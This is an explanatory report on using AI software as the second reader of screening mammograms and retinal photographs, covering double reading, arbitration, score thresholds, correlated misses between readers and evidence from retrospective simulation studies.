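# Replacing the human second reader with AI in cancer and retinal screening

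## How screening images are read and where AI can replace a reader

Screening programmes examine people who have no symptoms, to find disease while treatment can do the most good. Breast cancer screening uses a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of both breasts. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, uses a photograph of the back of each eye. Someone has to look at every image, and almost all of them are normal. A reader who has just passed two hundred normal mammograms can miss a small cancer in the next one, so most European breast programmes use double reading, in which a second reader also assesses each mammogram.

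Screening programmes are testing artificial intelligence (AI) software as a replacement for one of the two people who read a mammogram, and some already use it this way. In diabetic eye screening, software that works without a human reader has been on the US market since 2018. The effect on patients depends on how many people would otherwise have read the image and what happens when readers disagree.

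### One mammogram, two readers

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives figures for each stage of one programme, BreastScreen Norway. The programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years and takes two views of each breast. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). The median reading takes 25 seconds. If both radiologists give only 1s, the woman gets a normal result. If either gives a score of 2 or more, two or three radiologists discuss her images at a consensus meeting, which many programmes call arbitration, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. At the recall visit she has more images, often an ultrasound scan, and, if the suspicion remains, a needle biopsy to determine whether she has cancer.

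Of every 1,000 women screened in 2024, 72 had their images reviewed at a consensus meeting, 32 were recalled for tests and 6 had cancer. The meeting cleared more than half of the women whom a reader had flagged, but a cancer that both readers scored as negative never reaches it. *Breast screening* (2024), the NHS guidance for readers in England, states that arbitration can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot find more cancers.

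The same guidance makes double reading compulsory and requires a result within two weeks, but it leaves other choices to each local service. A service may hide the first reader's opinion from the second (blinding). It may arbitrate only when the readers disagree, or also when both have flagged the image, and it may use a panel or a single experienced third reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the records of five NHS services. Only one of the five blinded its second readers. Three arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, and the other two arbitrated every image that either reader had flagged. The share of women whose images went to arbitration ranged from 2.7% to 12.1%.

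*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that unblinded second readers, who can see the first reader's opinion, appear to copy some of the first reader's recalls. Where a service arbitrates only disagreements, a copied recall skips arbitration, and more healthy women come back for tests. An AI system that receives only the images cannot copy the first reader, so replacing an unblinded second reader with AI also makes the second opinion independent. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in Dutch screening, an independent human second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%.

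In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. There is no second reader to replace, so AI either assists the only reader or replaces them. Recall rates can also be much higher. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening. In one of them, radiologists at three American sites recalled nearly 12% of women, almost four times the Norwegian rate.

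### One retinal photograph, several grades of reader

Eye programmes divide the human work differently. England offers everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over an eye photograph every year, or every two years after two consecutive clear results. Under the pathway in NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening*, a primary grader first assigns a grade: R0 for no retinopathy, R1 for early changes, R2 for more advanced changes and R3 for the growth of abnormal new blood vessels, with M1 added if disease affects the macula, the centre of sharp vision. A secondary grader re-examines photographs graded R1, R2 or M1, and a sample of those graded R0. An arbitration grader settles disagreements. The clinical lead or a senior grader then reviews every image with referable disease and decides the next step, which may be a hospital eye clinic or closer surveillance.

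*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that the primary graders in mature programmes are trained people without a medical qualification. Ophthalmologists review only disputes and complex findings. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* reports that one programme following the NHS criteria rechecks a 15% sample of normal photographs.

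Usually, therefore, only one person reads a photograph of a healthy retina, while in Norway two people read a mammogram of a healthy breast. If software replaces the primary grader, nobody sees most of the normal retinal photographs, whereas one person still reads each normal mammogram if software replaces the second reader.

### How programmes keep score

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers that screening finds per 1,000 people screened, which was 6.3 in Norway in 2024. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged or recalled people who have the disease. For Norwegian recalls, it is about one in five. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom a reader clears.

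Specificity is easy to measure, since almost everyone screened is healthy. Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. Screening finds some cancers immediately, but others are found later, either as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, or as next-round cancers, which are found at the following screening visit. Only some of these later cancers were visible on the earlier images. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 876 cancers found at the screening visit, 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers. On the same images, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the 876 cancers found at screening, but 54.1% when they counted all three groups. Readers therefore need to know the follow-up period to interpret a sensitivity figure. Interval cancers take years to count, and the period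 differs between countries because Norway screens every two years and Britain every three.

Many studies of AI aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. They estimate the difference between the methods and declare success if even the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range stays inside the margin. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin chosen. Kelly and colleagues set theirs at five percentage points. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first human reader, so it passed easily. But a five-point loss of specificity would mean 50 more false flags per 1,000 healthy women, in services that recalled about 40 women per 1,000 in total. Arbitration would clear many of those flags but would give the arbitrators more work. Non-inferiority tests also compare rates, so an AI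 can pass while missing cancers in different women from those the human reader misses.

### Too few readers

Interest in replacing readers comes largely from a shortage of them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall at 32% of the consultant radiologists it needs, or 2,313 full-time posts, with a forecast of 40% for 2030. About 22% of breast radiologists are likely to retire in the coming years. In the United States, 79% of the breast radiologists surveyed for *Breast Imaging Staffing Shortages* (Bhole, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) described their practices as short of colleagues. Only 15.7% of those invited responded, and those who feel a shortage may be more likely to reply. According to Radiology Business' *Fewer radiologists are interpreting breast imaging exams, with key workforce implications*, the proportion of American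 radiologists who bill Medicare, the public insurer for older people, for breast imaging fell from about 47% in 2013 to 34% in 2022. Part of that fall reflects specialisation, since the share of dedicated breast radiologists rose over the same years.

It is unclear whether AI would relieve the shortage. Hovda and colleagues calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres, even after they rounded the reading time up to a minute. Replacing one of the two readers everywhere would therefore free 4.5% of their time. If this raised recalls from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra clinic visits would take more radiologist time than the AI had saved. In Britain, nearly three-quarters of radiology departments that use AI to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had so far made no difference to their workload, though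 this finding covers all of radiology, not just screening.

### From a score to a verdict

Most mammography systems give each image a continuous score for how suspicious it looks. Manufacturers use their own scales: Transpara, which is common in the European studies, scores images from 1 to 10, and others use 0 to 100. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, an image counted as abnormal at about 9.6 or higher on Transpara, above 30 on a second system and at 53.4 or higher on a third. These scores are not probabilities of cancer. Many systems also mark the suspicious areas so that a person can see what the score refers to.

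Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which an image counts as abnormal. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms. The table shows the size of this trade-off by applying percentages from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian analysis, to 10,000 women, 63 of whom have a cancer that radiologists found at screening.

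| Images the AI flags | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Flags without a screen-detected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (top 3%) | 51 | 12 | 249 |
| 1,000 (top 10%) | 59 | 4 | 941 |
| 3,000 (top 30%) | 62 | 1 | 2,938 |

Flagging the top 10% of images instead of the top 3% adds roughly 90 false flags for each extra cancer found. Going from 10% to 30% adds more than 600 per extra cancer, though the last row uses a separate score that the system produces for identifying normal images. The right-hand column makes the AI look slightly worse than it is, because the top 10% of images also included 38% of the interval cancers, which were found in women the programme had cleared.

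Radiologists also have a threshold for recalling women. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), 21 Dutch radiologists scored their suspicion from −100 to 100 during ordinary work. They recalled 2.33% of the women screened and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000. The scores suggested that recalling more women would have gained relatively little.

An AI threshold can become unsuitable because of distribution shift, a change in images or patients that makes the scores behave differently from when the threshold was set. Kelly and colleagues ran their system at two London services in 2023 and 2024, without affecting patients, using thresholds they had set on images from about 2016. In the first weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The machines, the patients and the readers' habits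 had all changed since the older images were taken. Similar differences can exist between clinics at the same time. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), one threshold flagged 5.0% of cases on one make of device and 23.5% on another.

Resetting the threshold fixes that kind of fault, but it doesn't help when the AI scores a cancer as plainly normal. In the Norwegian data used in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, the AI gave 880 of 949 screen-detected cancers the top score of 10 but scored 26 between 1 and 7, the low-risk band. Such a miss is a confident error, a wrong output whose score is far from the threshold and so gives no warning. Radiologists caught those 26 cancers because they also read the images.

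### Five ways to use the same software

News reports and even research papers often run together arrangements that leave two people, one person or nobody in front of a normal-looking image.

| Use | What the AI does | People who see a normal-looking image | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | Gives one of the two verdicts | One | The human reader if both verdicts are normal; human arbitrators if they differ |
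| AI shown to the readers | Displays scores and marks | Two in double reading, one in single reading | The human readers |
| Triage | Decides how many people read the image | Usually one | The human readers |
| Rule-out | Clears low-scoring images | None | The AI for cleared images, people for the rest |
| Autonomous system | Issues the screening result | None | The AI |

An AI used as an independent second reader relies on arbitration, in which people can dismiss its false alarms. Some simulations omit this step and recall a woman if either the human reader or the AI flags her, so the AI alone can trigger a recall. Even when AI replaces the second reader, some women's examinations still need two human readers. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found that their system could not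 accept about one examination in ten. Other studies, including *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), add AI to two human readers, so their results provide little evidence about removing one.

"Triage" has two meanings in studies of AI screening. De Vries and colleagues, who modelled 17 workflows with one AI tool at four thresholds, use it for workflows in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. More usually, it means that the AI's score sets the number of human readers, but the AI does not act as a reader itself. The best-known example is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which one radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on images that scored 8 or more, so the trial's results reflect the combined effect of triage and showing readers the AI's marks.

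Triage and rule-out can use the same scores, but a person reads the low-scoring images only in triage. Simulated rule-out schemes have cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations without a human reader. Based on the Norwegian percentages, clearing 70% would mean that 7,000 of every 10,000 women got a result no person had checked, and one of them would have a cancer that radiologists now find. Some designs also automatically recall people with the highest scores, so no person makes the decision at either end of the scale.

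In mammography, fully autonomous AI has served mainly as a research benchmark, and Sossavi and colleagues left it out of their pooled results because no clinic works that way. It is already used with patients in eye screening. A clinician sees the patients with positive results and can catch false positives, but no one checks a negative result before the patient's next photograph.

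## What an independent second reading adds, in theory

A second reader increases the number of cancers found only by catching ones the first reader missed. Two excellent readers who overlook the same tumours find no more together than either does alone, but a mediocre reader can be a useful partner if they miss different tumours. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) apply this principle to doctors who consult a chatbot for a second opinion. They argue that hospitals should judge an AI tool by both its accuracy and how much its failures overlap with those of their clinicians. The same reasoning applies to mammograms, where a short formula shows how much the overlap matters.

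### The chance that both readers miss

Let m₁ be the share of cancers that the first reader misses and m₂ the share that the second misses. If the misses were unrelated, both readers would miss a share of m₁ × m₂, so two readers who each miss 25% would jointly miss 6.25%. In practice misses tend to coincide. The correlation ρ measures how strongly: it is 0 when a miss by one reader makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 when both miss exactly the same cancers. The chance that both miss a cancer is

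m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁) · m₂(1−m₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap due to the correlation. The square root is the product of the two readers' standard deviations, since an outcome with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)).

If two human readers each miss 25% of cancers and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, together they miss 6.25% + 9.4% = 15.6%. If an AI that misses 20% replaces one of them, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the remaining reader's, the pair misses 5% + 5.2% = 10.2%. Out of 1,000 cancers, both readers would miss 102 instead of 156.

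Most of this gain comes from the lower correlation. If the AI missed 20% of cancers but kept the human correlation of 0.5, both readers would miss 13.7%. If it missed 25%, as a human does, but had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 11.9%. At that correlation, an AI that missed more cancers than a radiologist could still be the better second reader, as long as it missed fewer than about 37%.

The formula covers only whether at least one reader flags the cancer, and arbitration can still dismiss a correct flag. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after screening. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 occurred in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but the consensus meeting had cleared. A second reader that catches cancers the first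 tends to miss will often be the only one to flag them, so its value depends on whether the arbitrators accept its flags.

### Why people miss the same cancers

Two readers who never see each other's verdicts can still have strongly correlated misses, because they look at the same image. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built this into a statistical model of about 3.2 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. In the model, a radiologist's chance of flagging an image depends on the sum of two numbers, one for how readily that radiologist flags images and one for how suspicious the image looks to everybody. For any given image, the two readers decide independently.

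A simple case shows how this produces a correlation. Suppose that both readers catch the most obvious 60% of cancers, and that each independently misses the other 40% with a probability of 62.5%. Each reader then misses 25% of all cancers and the pair misses 15.6%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5. The same effect appeared in a 1986 software experiment that Amoei and colleagues recount. Twenty-seven independently written versions of one program each went through a million tests, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

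Three sets of screening data allow a rough estimate of ρ for human readers. The first is from the Norwegian study. The second is from the Oslo trial in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, in which women had both ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray technique. Separate radiologists read each kind of image, so the 3D readings revealed cancers that both readers of the ordinary mammograms had missed. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides the third, from English examinations in which the second reader reported not seeing the first reader's verdict. The English row covers women who had been screened before.

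| Data | Each reader misses | Both miss | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 230 cancers found on either kind of image | 37% and 34% | 24% | 0.5 |
| Norway, screen-detected and interval cancers | about 29% | 19% | about 0.5 |
| England, the same plus next-round cancers | 50% and 48% | 44% | 0.8 |

The English correlation is higher mainly because Quinn and colleagues included next-round cancers. Many of these were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram, so both readers were counted as missing them, and no second reader, human or AI, could have found them. For cancers that a reader had a fair chance of seeing, 0.5 is the more useful figure.

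### What a second person adds in practice

With a miss rate of 25% and a ρ of 0.5, the formula predicts that the second human reader contributes about 11% of the cancers that the pair finds. Real programmes come close to this. In the largest study, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick analysed a year of records from 33 English centres in CO-OPS, a trial of the order in which readers look at mammograms. Among 805,206 women, screening found 7,055 cancers, of which only the second reader spotted 627 (8.9%). That is one extra cancer for about every 1,300 women whose images a second person read.

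In the Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader contributed 82 of 698 cancers, or 11.7%. In the Norwegian data, 23% of screen-detected cancers were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. Either radiologist could have been the one who saw the cancer, so removing one of them would lose about half of that share, or between 11% and 12% of screen-detected cancers, which is similar to the Dutch figure.

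In the English study, the recall rate also depended heavily on arbitration. First readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. Together, the second readers and arbitrators found more cancers and recalled about 5,400 fewer women than first readers alone would have.

The cancers that only the second reader found were milder on average. Of these, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive tumours among them averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm among the others, and had reached fewer lymph nodes. Martiniussen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Norway. This can mean that the second reader catches dangerous cancers earlier, or that some of the additional finds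 would never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis, but detection counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, a news report on the English study, Yee also notes that only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's verdict from the second, so many of the second opinions were not fully independent. Yee adds that radiologists may work differently when they know nobody will read the images after them. If so, first readers' results in double reading are a poor guide to how single reading would perform.

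Some researchers think the gain is too small to justify the expense. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) used the records of 28,636 women in Barcelona. Double reading found 148 cancers, and the first reader alone would have found 137. The difference in detection rates, 5.17 against 4.78 per 1,000 women, was not statistically significant. Each of the 11 additional cancers cost €16,684 to find, about twice the average for single reading.

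The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the second reader adds nothing. The English study had 28 times as many women and found a gain of about 0.8 cancers per 1,000. In Barcelona, the researchers estimated that interval cancers would have risen from 16 to 27 with a single reader. The argument about cost is harder to dismiss, though Posso and colleagues call their results inconclusive because they did not measure long-term health. If their results hold, replacing the second human would be easier to justify, since an AI would have less to match. But the AI would also have to be compared with the cheaper option of using no second reader.

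### Whether AI misses different cancers

The correlation of 0.3 in the example is an assumption. Mammography studies suggest that AI and human misses overlap only in part, but they do not establish the exact correlation. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on Australian cancers. Experts had reviewed the women's earlier mammograms and identified cancers that both original readers should have seen. The models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those the readers had not missed. Cancers that are hard for people were somewhat harder for the AI too, but it still found most of them.

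In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of the total. The median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%, so a human reader working alongside the AI would have caught some of them, but fewer than half.

AI and human readers may also miss different kinds of cancer. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The study had only 26 cases, all chosen for that disagreement, so it cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

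*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this correlation more directly, but on a different task, in which people and four AI models judged whether images were real or synthetic. The correlation in correctness between people and any one model was 0.26 to 0.34, close to the assumed 0.3. Between one AI model and another, it was 0.66 to 0.84. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports a similar clustering of errors among seven AI systems, all of which failed on 11 of 32 difficult patient cases. If mammography systems behave like this, using a second AI to check the first would add much less than keeping a person.

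### What the average hides

Because a correlation summarises all cancers, it can hide a complete failure on a few of them. Suppose one type makes up 2% of cancers, the AI always misses it, and each human reader misses it half the time, independently of the other. Two human readers would both miss 25% of these cancers, while a human paired with the AI would miss 50%.

For women with this type of cancer, the risk of a false all-clear has doubled. Because the type accounts for only 2% of cancers, the 25-point rise in its miss rate adds only 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The overall rate could easily still fall from 15.6% to 10.2%, as in the earlier example. Of 10,000 cancers, the pair with the AI would then miss 540 fewer in total but 50 more of the 200 of this type. The change would be a success on average, and a study that reported only the total would describe it as a clear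 success.

The harm depends on how independently the two human readers miss cancers of this type. If both always missed the same half, they too would jointly miss 50%, and replacing one of them with the AI would not increase the number missed. The AI's blind spot does the most harm where human readers are inconsistent, because a second person then has the best chance of catching what the first overlooked.

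### One model reading every image

A human reader's blind spot affects only the images that person reads. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers who together read the mammograms of about 1.07 million English women. If one of the 360 could not recognise some type of cancer, the weakness would affect about one reading in 360, and the other reader would often recognise the cancer. If an AI serves as second reader throughout a programme, its weakness affects every woman's reading, and does so again at her next visit, when she would probably have had a different pair of human readers.

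Readers also vary within a session. In the same study, they recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman. Their sensitivity did not measurably fall, contrary to the common belief that tired readers miss more cancers, but whether a woman with a borderline image was recalled could depend on when the reader reached it. Differences between readers are larger. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) found that English pairs of two readers with high detection rates flagged more than 10.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, while pairs of two readers with low rates flagged fewer than 7.6. Across a whole programme, choosing the pairs deliberately brought no significant improvement over random pairing. This inconsistency is a fault, but it means that human readers do not all miss the same cancers.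 A fixed version of an AI normally gives the same image the same score each time, so running it again cannot correct an error.

Economists and philosophers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate for each member alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the danger is often overstated. Its main example is hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of applicants without one, however many algorithms the employers use.

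That reply does not apply to screening, which has a fixed threshold instead of a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed threshold, a variety of algorithms would let more people through. They also argue that a single algorithm's faults are easier to trace and remove because the outcomes depend on one system, and this does apply to screening. The advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault, but a programme that discovers a type of cancer its AI misses could update the software everywhere, or send those women's images to two human readers. Retraining 360 readers would take much longer.

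Human readers are not fully independent of one another either. They learn from similar courses and examples, and a ρ of 0.5 is a substantial overlap. In the Oslo trial, both readers of the ordinary mammograms missed 55 of the 230 cancers. Nearly all radiologists may miss certain types of cancer, and a programme staffed entirely by people could not easily discover this. An AI that recognises such a type would do so consistently across the programme, just as it repeats its errors.

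### How many women it takes to notice a rare fault

Suppose that 8 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer and that a fault in the AI affects one cancer in 200. The fault would then affect one woman in every 25,000 screened. A trial that assigned 50,000 women to AI-supported reading would include two such cancers on average, and would have about a one in seven chance of including none.

Even those two would be hard to recognise. If the human partner catches one, the other appears months or years later as an interval cancer. At the Norwegian rate of 1.9 per 1,000, about 95 interval cancers would occur among 50,000 women anyway, and chance alone could move that number up or down by nearly 20. The more common fault in the earlier example, affecting 2% of cancers, would also be hard to notice. It affects one cancer per 6,250 women, but only a quarter of those cancers are additional misses,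 so it adds one missed cancer per 25,000 women.

If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the probability at which an event would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in n cases. This gives p ≈ 3/n.

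The 50,000 women in the imagined trial would have about 400 cancers. If the AI missed none of them in a particular way, the true rate of that kind of miss could still be as high as 3 in 400, or one in 133 cancers. To rule out a rate as high as one in 200, researchers would need 600 cancers without such a miss, which means screening 75,000 women. They would need to screen 375,000 women to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the researchers know what kind of miss to look for and that the software stays the same. They would have to restart the count after any update that changes how the AI scores images.

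Showing that two readers fail independently takes a lot of data too. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital should accept an AI tool only if the hospital can show that the clinician and the tool err on the same case less than 1.2 times as often as independence would predict. In their worked example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the tool in 7.5%. Even if their errors were independent, the pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

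Researchers can assemble 600 known cancers from stored mammograms without screening anyone new, which eases the shortage of cases. But they can detect a fault only through cancers that someone later diagnosed and linked to the earlier images.

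## Retrospective studies that simulate AI as the second reader

Researchers can use stored mammograms to estimate how well an AI second reader would perform, without changing anyone's care. They need to know each human reader's verdict on the images and which women later had cancer. They run the AI on the images, substitute its verdict for one reader's, and work out who would have gone on to arbitration or recall. The comparison uses the same images with and without the AI, so differences between groups of women cannot distort it. An archive can also supply thousands of cancers that a trial would need years to collect.

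In January 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues from Google Health and other institutions published an early study of this kind, which tested an AI on stored mammograms from almost 26,000 British and just over 3,000 American women. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* reported that the AI reduced false positives and false negatives.

If the AI flags an image that both original readers cleared, the records don't show whether arbitrators would have recalled the woman or what further tests would have found, because nobody arbitrated the image or examined her further. Every simulation has to assume an outcome for these cases, and the results depend heavily on which assumption the researchers choose.

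### Five British services

Kelly and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2020 Google system. In the retrospective phase, they drew 25,000 women from each of five NHS services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016, and kept 115,973 after exclusions. Of these women, 2,001 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The AI flagged 1,082 of the cancers (54.1% sensitivity), and the first human reader flagged 874 (43.7%). The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, so it also flagged about 1,000 more women without cancer, or roughly five for each additional cancer it flagged.

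Of the 1,082 cancers the AI flagged, the services had diagnosed 282 only later. These were 84 interval cancers (25.0% of all interval cancers) and 198 next-round cancers. Among the flagged interval cancers, the AI marked the correct breast in 88% and the lesion itself in 58%. It therefore marked the lesion on images from the earlier screening visit for about one in seven of all interval cancers.

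The AI did best with women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for a human reader to use for comparison. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. Among women with previous screens, it flagged more than the human readers did. The AI significantly reduced false positives at first screens, which made up 14% of the total, but not in the study as a whole, although Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* states that it "significantly reduced false positives".

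Kelly and colleagues then paired the AI with one of the two original readers. This pair found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Of the 231 cancers gained, 215 were high-risk, as were 35 of the 40 lost. The researchers defined high-risk broadly, as any invasive cancer or high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ.

The gain is less certain than the loss. Neither human reader flagged the 231 cancers, so the service did not recall these women, and doctors diagnosed the cancers months or years later. The AI's flag would have helped them only if arbitrators had accepted it and further tests had found a tumour that may still have been tiny. The 40 probably include cancers that screening did find, but a few may be cancers that a reader flagged and arbitration then dismissed, because the simulation counts every cancer that reached arbitration or assessment.

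On its own, the AI failed to flag 76 of the 876 cancers that the services had found at screening. The remaining human reader must have caught at least 36 of those, since the pair lost no more than 40 cancers of any kind, or about one for every 2,900 women. Removing the second human reader would have mattered in those 40 cases, and the AI's score on each would show whether it fell just below the threshold for flagging or far below it.

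Even an archive of this size contains few cancers from smaller subgroups of women. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, but this subgroup had only 21 cancers, so the difference amounts to one cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup.

### How much reading time the AI saves

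The same study measured workload in screening reads. It counted one arbitration as five reads because an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and an ordinary read took 25.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening reads | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Arbitrations, counted as five reads each | 38,700 | 62,040 |
| Total | 288,616 | 195,983 |

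The total falls by 32% rather than by half because arbitrations rise by 60% and about 9,000 women whose images were unsuitable for the AI still need two human readers.

The result is not very sensitive to the figure of five reads per arbitration. Using the AI saves 115,973 screening reads and adds 4,668 arbitrations, so the saving would vanish only if each arbitration took as much staff time as about 25 reads (115,973 ÷ 4,668). At 25 seconds a read, that is just over ten minutes of staff time, which a panel of three would use in about three and a half minutes.

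Hovda and colleagues give a reason to think that a consensus case takes more work than five reads. Norwegian consensus meetings also average 132 seconds per case, but two or three radiologists attend them. To be cautious, the researchers assumed that a consensus case takes 2.5 radiologists five minutes and a screening read takes one minute, which makes a consensus case equal to 12.5 reads. Using 12.5 instead of 5 in the British calculation reduces the saving from 32% to 17%.

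They estimate that Norwegian radiologists spend 6.5 full-time years annually on screen reading, 2.9 on consensus meetings and about 6.3 on recall visits. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 years. If consensus cases rose by 60%, as arbitrations did in the British simulation, the extra meeting time would cancel out more than half of that saving. Each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If recalls also rose from 3.2% to 4.5% of women, radiologists would have more work than before.

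The British calculation leaves out recall visits, because Kelly and colleagues could not know how many cases flagged by AI would be recalled after arbitration. If a British visit also takes an hour, the 92,633 reads saved would take about as much time as 640 visits, so a rise in the recall rate of little more than half a percentage point would cancel the saving. The time saved might also not go to the staff who arbitrate, since some NHS services use radiographers for screening reads but not for arbitration.

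### What happens to images that only the AI flags

The assumption least favourable to AI is that examinations flagged only by the AI yield no extra cancers. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated AI as the second reader of 275,900 British and Hungarian examinations. When the AI disagreed with the first reader and there was no original arbitration decision, they used the original second reader's verdict. For AI-only flags that verdict was always "normal", so the AI had almost no way to add cancers. This approach avoids exaggerating the benefit of AI-only flags but barely tests whether they have any. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the pair with the AI found 2,683 cancers and the two humans found 2,792.

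A Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, based on 122,969 examinations, omitted the outcome of such images from its results. It reported fewer recalls and higher sensitivity, but Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* that the omission makes both figures unreliable.

Elhakim and colleagues replaced the first reader with the AI system Transpara in 257,671 examinations, almost every screening mammogram taken in the Region of Southern Denmark over four years. When the AI and the remaining reader disagreed and there was no original arbitration decision to use, a simulated arbitrator decided, with about the same sensitivity and specificity as the real ones. The researchers tested two thresholds, a lower one that matched the first reader's sensitivity and a higher one that matched the first reader's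 specificity.

| | Two human readers | AI and one human, threshold 9.57 | AI and one human, threshold 9.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Images arbitrated | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers recalled | 1,479 | 1,425 | 1,413 |
| Interval cancers recalled | 30 | 130 | 109 |

The two thresholds differed by 0.14 on a ten-point scale, but arbitrations rose by 38% at one and 78% at the other. At both thresholds, the AI pair missed some cancers that screening had found and found some that it had missed. Part of the loss comes from the method. The original readers had recalled every screen-detected cancer, so the AI pair could not find more of these cancers than they did. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, which compared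 a different AI system with first readers in the same region.

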